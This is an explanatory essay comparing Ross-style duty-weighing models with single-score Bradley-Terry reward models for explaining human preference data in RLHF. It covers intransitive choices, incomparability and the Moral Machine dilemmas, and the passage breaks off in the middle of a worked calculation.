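# Do models that weigh several duties explain human preference data better than a single reward score?

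## The question, and how preference data are collected and modelled

Companies train chatbots partly on human choices. A person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same request and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference pair. Suppose a user says they are locked out of their flat and asks how to open the door without a key. Answer A explains step by step how to pick the lock. Answer B recommends a locksmith and withholds the instructions because the door might be someone else's. Answer A helps the user more, but it is also more dangerous for whoever lives there if the user is lying. The annotator has to give up some helpfulness or some safety.

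Say the annotator picks A. The standard model gives each answer a single score for how good it is given the request, and the choice implies that A probably scored higher. Moral philosophers such as W. D. Ross, and many psychologists, would say the annotator weighed the good done to the user against the risk to a stranger, and found that the good outweighed the risk. A duty-weighing model is meant to imitate this. It rates each option on several considerations and combines the ratings to predict the choice. A consideration here is any difference between options that a researcher can measure separately, including moral duties but also the length of an answer. The question is whether such models explain people's choices better than a single score does.

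### Collecting the pairs

Developers use preference pairs to train chatbots through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank possible answers by some criterion. Second, where several people ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which can then score any answer, including ones no human has read. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

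What a worker's choice means depends on the criterion they were given. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built two datasets at the AI company Anthropic. For one, crowdworkers asked for help or advice and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. A worker on either task would probably choose the lock-picking answer, but that choice would count for it in the helpfulness data and against it in the harmlessness data. The helpfulness conversations also tended to become more beneficial and the others more harmful, which Bai and colleagues believed made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

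For *BeaverTails* (2023), a later dataset with 361,903 comparisons, crowdworkers ranked the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One answer in the lock pair would rank higher for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Other developers decide in advance which criterion takes priority. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an AI judge to choose the more harmless answer and to consider helpfulness only when the two are equally harmless. Under that rule, the judge would choose the locksmith answer no matter how useful the other answer is or how unlikely a burglary is.

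Preference datasets leave out much of the information annotators could provide. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces with five or eight levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a plain A or B. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. An annotator who found the lock question easy and one who found it agonising can therefore leave the same record. The label "chosen" also means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative shown, and both may have been bad.

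It isn't always clear whose judgment preference data capture. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne draws this contrast and suggests that vague instructions may partly explain the low agreement among annotators. The contrast matters here because a model that fits InstructGPT-style data very well may have recovered the company's instructions rather than what the annotators themselves thought right. Outsiders can rarely check this because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

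### One number per answer

The most common reward model, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the method, sets it out, is a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the single scores of the two answers, and σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the lock-picking answer scores 1.2 and the locksmith answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the lock-picking answer 69% of the time. Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

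In training, each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator picked the lock-picking answer and 1.17 if the annotator picked the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty small over many thousands of pairs. If 69 of 100 annotators pick the lock-picking answer, the average penalty is smallest when the difference between the scores is 0.8. The same difference minimises the penalty whether 69 people were certain of one answer and 31 equally certain of the other, or all 100 were torn and leaned slightly one way.

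Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". In *Lecture 8*, he lists what goes into the model's single score, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture. This alone is not an objection to the model, since a house price also sums up many things in one number and predicts fairly well which of two houses will sell for more. Whether the single score loses anything depends on how people combine the considerations. If they use a fixed weighted sum of duties, for example, the result is itself a single score.

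### Ross's duties

The best-known philosophical account of how people weigh duties comes from Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*. Ross imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then finding that he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He would break it, and held that almost all moralists except Kant accept that doing so is sometimes right. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exception in favour of relieving distress. For G. E. Moore, the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so breaking the promise is right because preventing the accident does more good. Ross thought both accounts too simple. He held that the duties to keep the promise and to relieve distress are both real, and that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty".

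Ross called such considerations prima facie duties. That an act keeps a promise would make it one's duty if nothing else of moral importance were true of it, but usually something else is. The original list has seven entries:

- fidelity, which covers promises and also not lying, since entering a conversation implies an undertaking to tell the truth
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for services received
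- justice, meaning the distribution of happiness according to merit
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of Ross's duties as basic, because he went on to argue that justice and self-improvement fall under a general duty to produce good.

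In the main argument against a single quantity of good, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other effects equal. If only the total mattered, one would have to break the promise. Ross thought hardly anyone believes this, and that only a much greater gain would justify breaking the promise.

Ross declined to say how much greater. He thought some duties are in general more pressing than others: not harming people usually comes before doing them good, and promises, debts of gratitude and reparation carry great weight. Beyond that, he held that there are "no general rules". The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but Ross denied that anyone can work out this balance from its parts. He compared the task to judging a poem, where nobody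 reaches a verdict on the whole by logical steps from its particular beauties and defects. In morals, too, the final judgment is a fallible opinion about the whole case, and whoever acts on it takes a "moral risk".

John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no method of weighing them is only "half a conception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Ross's behalf that Rawls's own method, a strict ranking of principles, forbids even a trivial violation of a right that would bring a massive benefit to the worst off. The AI judge that looks at harmlessness first has the same problem, because it must let a trivial risk outweigh any benefit. But Rawls's complaint also matters for predicting choices, which this reply doesn't address. If the weights can be anything at all in each new case, the theory fits every possible choice and so can't predict any. A duty-weighing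 model therefore needs a rule for the weights, which Ross refused to supply and researchers usually estimate from the choices themselves.

Ross was writing about what makes acts right, not about how annotators think. But he tests moral theories against "what we really think", and that part of his account is open to evidence. Ross also observed that a person who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and owes the other party something to make up for it. A preference pair can't show this, because it records only which response was preferred.

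Developers often say that a model should be "helpful, honest and harmless". These three ideals resemble the duties of beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence, as Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Value Benchmark*, a test of what language models pick up from people's choices. In the lock example, beneficence toward the user is a reason to give the instructions, and non-maleficence toward a possible victim is a reason to withhold them.

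Programmers had tried to implement Ross's theory much earlier. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a 2004 program named W.D., whose users had to enter numbers for how far each action satisfied or violated each duty. It also describes W.D.'s successor, MedEthEx, which gave advice on medical dilemmas and learned from experts' judgments. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), MedEthEx took its duties from a standard work on biomedical ethics, gave each one a weight and favoured the action with the largest weighted sum.

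### How much of the data is moral

Few preference pairs resemble a medical dilemma. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers labelled 6,501 entries from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with the human value each one involved. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, duty and accountability for just under 10%, well-being and peace for 6%, and justice together with human and animal rights for 3%. The labels describe what both the chosen and rejected answers are about, so they can't show why an annotator preferred one answer. The lock question, for example, would probably be labelled information seeking, although the choice between its answers depends on harm. Even so, much of this data concerns whether an answer is useful, clear or pleasant to read, so a model could predict most of it well and still handle moral conflicts very badly.

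### What "explain better" can mean

One meaning of "explain better" is to predict new choices more accurately. A researcher fits both models to some of the pairs, then measures each model's held-out accuracy, which is the share of the remaining pairs it predicts correctly. Testing on separate pairs matters because a model with more adjustable weights can nearly always fit the original choices more closely, whether or not it captures a real pattern.

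Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If people judge 90% of acts acceptable, a model that labels every act acceptable is right 90% of the time, even though it can't tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. In such cases, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (such as an act people condemned) above a random negative one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing or for the model that labels every act acceptable.

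A model can also explain better by learning from fewer choices. If a researcher specifies in advance that help and harm are what matter, the model has two weights to estimate, and a few dozen choices may be enough. A large reward model that starts from the raw text may need thousands, though with that many it may well do as well or better. A comparison at one dataset size can therefore miss the smaller model's advantage.

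Identifying people's reasons for their choices is harder than predicting the choices, and a model that predicts well may still get the reasons wrong. The lock-picking answer is probably longer than the other one, and Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known biases in preference data. A model that includes helpfulness but not length will attribute the effect of length to helpfulness. To separate the two, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. Even a single score that predicts perfectly doesn't show why people chose as they did, while a duty-weighing model always includes reasons, which may be wrong.

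All of these comparisons are limited by the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given that people answer the same question differently. In *BeaverTails*, crowdworkers agreed on which answer was more helpful only 62.39% of the time. Assuming this is the rate at which two randomly drawn workers agree, the ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. If every pair split people in the same proportion, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 75% of the time. If instead people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be about 62%. The ceiling lies somewhere between, so 70% on data like these could be close to the best any model can do. This ceiling applies to models without information about who is choosing. Some of the disagreement may come from people with steady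 but different views, and a model given the chooser's identity can use those differences to exceed the ceiling.

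## When weighing several duties predicts something a single score cannot

Most duty-weighing models make exactly the same predictions as a single score. The simplest kind rates each answer on several duties, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the difference between the two totals through the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the lock-picking answer rates 4 for help and 2 for risk to a stranger, while the locksmith answer rates 1 and 0. If an annotator gives help a weight of 0.4 and risk a weight of −0.2, the totals are 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. These totals equal the single scores in the earlier example, so the model predicts the same 69% chance that the annotator will pick the lock-picking answer.

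In general:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ wₖ(dₖ(A) − dₖ(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) = Σ wₖdₖ(A)

Here dₖ(A) is A's rating on duty k, and wₖ is the weight of that duty. The middle expression compares the answers duty by duty and then adds up the weighted differences. The right one adds up each answer's weighted ratings and then compares the totals. Both give the same result, so an annotator's choices alone can't show which method they used.

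Ross rejected fixed weights, but a single score can still match the predictions of a model whose weights vary with the situation. If the user adds that the flat belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday, the weight on risk might change from −0.2 to −1. The totals would then be −0.4 and 0.4, and the predicted share for the lock-picking answer would fall to 31%. Both answers respond to the same request, so they share the new weights and each still has one total. A reward model takes the request as input along with the answer, so with enough data it can learn how the totals change with the request.

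The same is true of any rule that computes a total from one answer's own ratings, including rules with thresholds or diminishing returns. This includes some non-compensatory rules, such as the AI judge's rule of using helpfulness only to break ties in harmlessness. If both ratings run from 1 to 5, then 5 × harmlessness + helpfulness gives the same verdicts, because one step of harmlessness outweighs the largest possible lead in helpfulness. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) make the related point that training a system on a weighted sum of several rewards is equivalent to training it on a single reward. They often prefer non-linear combinations, but a non-linear formula that turns an answer's ratings into one number also produces a single score.

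### Where the equivalence fails

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score and also requires odds to multiply. If people favour A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favour A over C by 6 to 1. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that they favour A over C by at least the larger of the first two odds, here 3 to 1. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that they choose A over C at least half the time. Lee and Chen (2025) note in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that most statistical models of paired comparisons assume some underlying ranking of this sort. If most people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, even the weakest condition fails and no single score can fit, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's.

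Four kinds of duty-weighing can violate at least one of these conditions:

- An annotator's weights may depend on the pair. Take three answers that rate 1, 2 and 3 on both help and risk, and an annotator who ignores one-point differences in risk but takes two-point differences very seriously. This annotator picks 2 over 1 and 3 over 2 for their helpfulness, but 1 over 3 for its safety, which is a circle.
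- An annotator may count how many duties favour each answer and ignore by how much. This can also produce a circle.
- An annotator may refuse to rank two answers. Refusals would then cluster on pairs where the duties conflict sharply.
- Different people may weigh the duties differently. Each of them may have a perfectly good single score, but their pooled odds no longer multiply, and their pooled choices can form a circle.

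### Counting duties

Suppose three answers have these ratings:

| Answer | Help | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are scored on help, honesty and harmlessness. B beats A on honesty and harmlessness, C beats B on help and harmlessness, and A beats C on help and honesty. An annotator who picks the answer that wins on more duties therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If each answer's scores add up to 6, a weighted sum with equal weights predicts a 50-50 split on every pair. Unequal weights can break the tie, but they produce a ranking, and any ranking gets at least one of the three choices wrong. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of the three choices would learn equal scores and do no better than chance. Studies of kidney allocation can address whether individual people count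 duties this way.

The same circle can appear when each annotator considers only one duty. Suppose one cares only about helpfulness, one only about honesty and one only about harmlessness. Each has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B and two prefer A to C. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that three annotators are enough to produce preferences that no reward model can represent.

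Choice frequencies can sometimes distinguish these explanations. The annotator who counts makes each choice in the circle 100% of the time, while the three annotators together make each one two-thirds of the time. No mixture of rankings can exceed two-thirds on all three choices, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of them. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a test based on this kind of mixture, in which a chooser draws a ranking at random each time. A circle with rates of 80% would fail the test, which would point to something other than people with different rankings, while rates of 60% would be consistent with either explanation.

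### Pooling people with different weights

Disagreement between people can also distort the data without producing a circle. Suppose two equally large groups each follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. One group scores A 2 points above B, and the other scores A 1 point below B. Both groups score B 2 points above C.

| Pair | Score differences in the two groups | Share choosing the first answer in each group | Pooled share | Pooled odds |
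|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 and −1 | 88.1% and 26.9% | 57.5% | 1.35 |
| B over C | 2 and 2 | 88.1% and 88.1% | 88.1% | 7.39 |
| A over C | 4 and 1 | 98.2% and 73.1% | 85.7% | 5.97 |

If the pooled data fit the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C would be 1.35 × 7.39, or about 10, but they are only about 6. The data also violate strong stochastic transitivity, since people choose A over C less often than they choose B over C, even though most people prefer A to B.

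But A still beats B and C, and B still beats C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would predict the right favourite in every pair, so its held-out accuracy wouldn't suffer, though its probabilities would be wrong. The gap is also hard to detect. With 400 choices on each pair, it would be a little over two standard errors, and preference datasets usually have only a handful of annotators per pair. A researcher who compares only accuracy could therefore miss this kind of disagreement, even in a large dataset.

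Giving each person a separate score would solve the problem if the data record who made each choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings, which can have two peaks where annotators disagree. This could handle the example above, where only A divides the groups. But the method treats the ratings of two answers as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like one answer also tend to like another.

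### Models that can represent circles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a general preference model, which describes each answer with several numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and

P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping the answers flips the sign of the expression in brackets, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If instead the three answers are 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each one beats the next about 70% of the time, slightly more than any mixture of rankings allows.

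Zhang and colleagues tested the model on circular preferences they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On four such sets, the Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the choices correctly, and the general model predicted 100%. Because the researchers constructed these circles, the result doesn't show how often annotators produce them.

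On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model beat the Bradley-Terry model by 7.4 percentage points when both were built on a small language model and by 1.3 points when both were built on a larger one. These gains probably don't come from handling circular preferences, because RewardBench compares only two answers to each request, and a single score could in principle rank every pair correctly. The general model may do better because its extra numbers make it easier to train.

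Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combined a Bradley-Terry part, for the overall ranking, with a general part, for circular preferences. They tested the combination on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers, a task that doesn't require circular preferences. With the larger of their two language models, the Bradley-Terry model scored 70.10%, the general model 70.08% and the combination 70.95%. They also found that the part meant for circular preferences may have captured some of the overall ranking.

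*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) set out a general method for splitting comparisons into a ranking and a circular remainder, and warned that the remainder need not be error. Data can have a circular part without containing any actual circles, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains. Suppose the ranking part favours A over B by 1, B over C by 1 and A over C by 2. A circular part of size 1 adds 1 to each of the first two and subtracts 1 from the last, giving 2, 2 and 1. A still beats C, so counting circles would reveal nothing wrong, but the margin is 1 instead of the 4 (2 + 2) that the Bradley-Terry model would require.

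### How often people's choices form circles

Random error can make someone's choices circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) even when their underlying preferences are not. Someone who picks at random on all three pairs will produce a circle 25% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each of them had a fixed ranking and departed from it equally often on every pair, 68% agreement would mean that each choice matched the ranking 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Three such choices would form a circle 16% of the time. Finding circles in 10% or 15% of human triples would therefore be very little evidence that people's underlying preferences are circular.

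Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured how often language models judging long answers formed circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The paper doesn't report a human rate, although its dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences. Most of those preferences can't form circles because they come from online forums, where the answer with more votes counts as preferred, and vote totals always produce a ranking. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

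The best evidence that people have truly circular preferences comes from economics. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times along with choice frequencies to separate these preferences from noise. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so a circle of quick choices is hard to attribute to indecision. In two datasets, a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity reflected circular preferences that no model combining a fixed ranking with noise could explain. The weight people give each duty could plausibly also depend on which two chatbot answers they are comparing, but nobody seems to have applied the method to such comparisons.

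Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain the inconsistent choices of seven language models. They had each model repeatedly compare every pair among 50 items in four tasks. Then they simulated how often noisy choices from a single ranking would violate strong stochastic transitivity. The models violated it more often than the simulated choices in nearly every case, and changing the wording or the order of the options didn't explain the difference. In one moral dilemma about whom a car should hit, a model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

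Confusion about a fact can evidently produce the same inconsistency as a conflict between duties. Two of the four tasks were factual, and models were also inconsistent about which of two cities had more people. One model placed Denver third in some of its apparent rankings and 41st in another.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each choice comes from one of several sets of scores. They also fitted it to human choices from the same car dilemmas. One set of scores, accounting for 59% of the choices, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. The split looks like people weighing duties differently, but the researchers tested for noise only in the language models and haven't independently checked that the sets of scores correspond to anything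 real. The same person could also switch outlooks from one dilemma to the next.

### Annotators who won't rank

All of these models assume that annotators choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, published in July, let them answer in four ways: A is better, B is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each of these responses a strength:

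- A is better: S/2, where S is the sum of A's leads over B on all the duties, with deficits counted as negative
- B is better: −S/2
- equally good: α, which is higher for people who often call things equal
- incomparable: γD + β, where D measures how unevenly A's leads are spread across the duties, γ is the annotator's sensitivity to conflict, and β is a general tendency to call things incomparable

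D is the standard deviation of the leads multiplied by the square root of the number of duties. The probability of a response is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four responses.

Suppose there are two duties, help and safety, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If A leads by 3 points on both, the leads are even, so D is 0, and the model gives an 88% chance that the annotator will call A better. If A leads by 3 on help and trails by 3 on safety, as the lock-picking answer might, S is 0 and D is about 4.2, and the model gives a 95% chance of "incomparable". If the answers are level on both duties, the most likely response is "equally good", at 35%. An ordinary single score makes the same prediction in the last two cases because the totals are equal in both.

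With only one duty, no conflict is possible, so D is always 0. Setting β to minus infinity then rules out "incomparable" and gives a 1970 version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Setting α to minus infinity as well rules out ties and gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Discarding responses has a similar effect even when there are several duties. If a researcher keeps only the cases where the annotator called A or B better, the probability of A among them is σ(S), where S is the difference between two totals. This model differs from a single score only in what it predicts about the discarded responses. According to Drago and colleagues, discarding them is common practice. Chawla and colleagues similarly kept only the definite choices for a set of jokes where annotators could answer "neither funnier".

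Drago and colleagues have illustrated the model only in a GridWorld, a simple simulated environment, and not yet with human data. They also prove that the duties can't be fully recovered from the responses. With two duties, the responses don't identify which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of ratings fit the data equally well, so the model could show that an annotator felt a conflict without showing which duties conflicted.

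### Whether duties need a common scale

Some philosophers hold that values such as mercy and justice are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. If so, giving help a weight of 0.4 and risk a weight of −0.2 implies an exchange rate that doesn't exist. Incommensurability is different from incomparability, which means that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Saving a life is better than telling a small joke well, whether or not any unit measures both. Ross seems to have accepted incommensurability without incomparability, since he thought one act usually had the better balance of duties, even though nobody could calculate it.

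Annotators still choose when duties conflict, for example between a helpful but risky answer and a safe but useless one, and anyone who chooses consistently produces a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they are transitive. The model's scores only have to put the answers in the right order, so they need not measure a common kind of value.

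Incommensurability is at least as much of a problem for weighted sums of duties as for single scores, because a weighted sum needs weights that set how much help makes up for a given amount of harm. A single score can be trained on which answer people preferred overall, without modeling how they traded one duty against another.

The reply is weaker against incomparability, because clicking on an answer doesn't prove that someone thought it was better. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing a choice on people who can't decide violates their rationality. Annotators who can't decide but have to click on something may choose at random, and the resulting 50-50 split looks the same as a tie between equally good answers.

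A small improvement to one answer could help to tell the two kinds of model apart. Suppose people split evenly between an answer that explains how to pick a lock and one that suggests calling a locksmith, and a researcher then makes the lock-picking instructions slightly clearer. If 95% prefer the clearer version to the original, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, predicts that 95% will also prefer it to the locksmith answer. If people split evenly because they couldn't compare the two answers, the split should stay near 50-50. But a split near 50-50 could also mean that people make more mistakes when the answers are very different, because those may be harder to compare than nearly identical ones.

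## The Moral Machine: fifteen million choices about whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car can stay in its lane and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicks the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Although the decisions have nothing to do with chatbots, each is a choice between two options, and researchers know exactly how the options differ.

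Each group contains one to five characters of 20 types, including men, girls, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Awad and colleagues put 13 dilemmas in each session. One is completely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts twice each: humans and pets, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit, high and low social value, and more characters and fewer. An age dilemma might have a boy on one side and an elderly man on the other, so the two groups differ only in age. The site also randomises which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

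Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

### Three ways to score a side

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 choices in which both groups were pedestrians. They fitted three simple models, each of which gives a side of the road a value v:

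- lives alone: v = Σ uᵢlᵢ, where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the value of one such character
- rules alone: v = Σ λₘfₘ, where fₘ is 1 if rule m applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the weight of the rule
- hybrid: v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

The first rule penalises a side if the car has to swerve to save it, because swerving kills people who would otherwise have been safe. The second penalises pedestrians crossing illegally, on the theory that they have given up some of their right to protection. All three models then use the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probability of sparing the left side is σ(v_left − v_right).

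The hybrid looks like a small version of Ross's theory, with a duty to save lives and a duty not to kill bystanders. But it adds everything up into one value per side, so it is also a single-score model.

As a benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the hybrid. The network receives the full description of both sides, so it can learn to give a child a different weight depending on who is in the other lane.

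### Correcting a simple model against a neural network

To improve a model like the hybrid, a researcher would normally look for the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from what people chose. With millions of different dilemmas, this mostly turns up flukes. Let f be the true share of people who would spare the left side in some dilemma, g the simple model's prediction, and y the share in the data, which is f plus random noise with variance s². Then, on average,

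(y − g)² = (f − g)² + s²

The largest gaps between model and data are therefore often the ones with the most noise. Agrawal and colleagues compared the simple model with the network's prediction, f̂, instead. A network trained on enough choices smooths out flukes, because it also learns from similar dilemmas. This comparison is a better guide than the raw data if, on average,

2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)² < s²

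The network's errors must add less to the comparison than the noise does. Nobody knows f, so the researchers couldn't check this directly. They assumed the dataset was large enough once the network predicted new choices better than the simple model. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, the network needed about 100,000 choices to do this. With fewer, the simple models did better.

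In the dilemma with the largest gap between the hybrid and the data, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 participants, 99.4% let the people die. The hybrid predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice. The hybrid was therefore probably right and the recorded 99.4% wrong, so fitting that figure would have made the model worse.

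The gaps between the hybrid's and the network's predictions were more informative. In one dilemma, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. The earlier paper reports that 78% of participants saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the hybrid predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people also follow a rule of putting humans before animals, regardless of who is crossing legally.

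They repeated the procedure four times. They first added the site's six contrasts as rules, then finer contrasts (such as pregnant women against other people), and finally combinations of the contrasts with the car's position and the crossing signals. The number of weights grew from 22 to more than 200.

The researchers found these patterns by reading through lists of dilemmas. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, call this the "method of staring" and use a language model to do it instead. They tested this on a non-moral task in which people choose between two products rated by four experts of different reliability. The best resulting model matched a large neural model of human behaviour. One of the best models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, so it fell between a weighted sum and a non-compensatory rule of following that expert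 alone. Nobody appears to have run the automated version on moral dilemmas yet.

### What the gains mean

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest:

| Model | Held-out accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Lives alone | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With finer contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
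| With two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Final model, with three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Ceiling | 0.804 | 0.890 |

The ceiling is the accuracy of predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma. But the researchers calculated it on the same choices that determined the majority, so it is too high. A dilemma that only one person answered counts as perfectly predictable. If two people answer by tossing a coin, this method scores 75% on average, although no method could average more than 50% on new answers. The true ceiling is therefore below 80.4%, and the best models are closer to it than they appear in the table.

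Most of the accuracy comes from knowing who is on each side. In the earlier paper, which used 12.5 million choices, a model that just counted the characters on each side predicted only 57.1% of choices correctly, partly because the two groups are the same size in most of the contrasts. Separate values for humans and animals raised this to 63.0%, and a separate value for each of the 20 character types raised it to 73.2%.

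Adding the two rules to the lives-alone model improves it by 3.7 percentage points, which is good evidence that people care about more than who dies. But the hybrid also produces a single score, so the gain isn't evidence against using one. The lives-alone model does worse because it lacks information about the swerving and the signals. A reward model that could read the whole description of the dilemma would have that information.

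Any evidence against a single score has to come from the 1.2-point gain from the hybrid to the final model. The network achieves the same gain without being given the contrasts that matter. An automated search through two-way and three-way combinations of the hybrid's own features gained much less, reaching 75.7% to 75.9%.

### Whether a side's value depends on the other side

The added contrasts are coded by the type of dilemma. "Humans vs. Animals" switches on only when one side is all human and the other all animal. The weights of the final model show how much it matters. A man is worth 0.339 and a dog 0.333, which is practically the same. Suppose a man is in the car's path, a dog is in the other lane, and there are no signals. The man then gets 1.034 for being a human facing an animal and another 0.828 because the car is heading for him, minus the general penalty of 0.427 for having to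 swerve. His lead over the dog is

0.339 − 0.333 + 1.034 + 0.828 − 0.427 = 1.441

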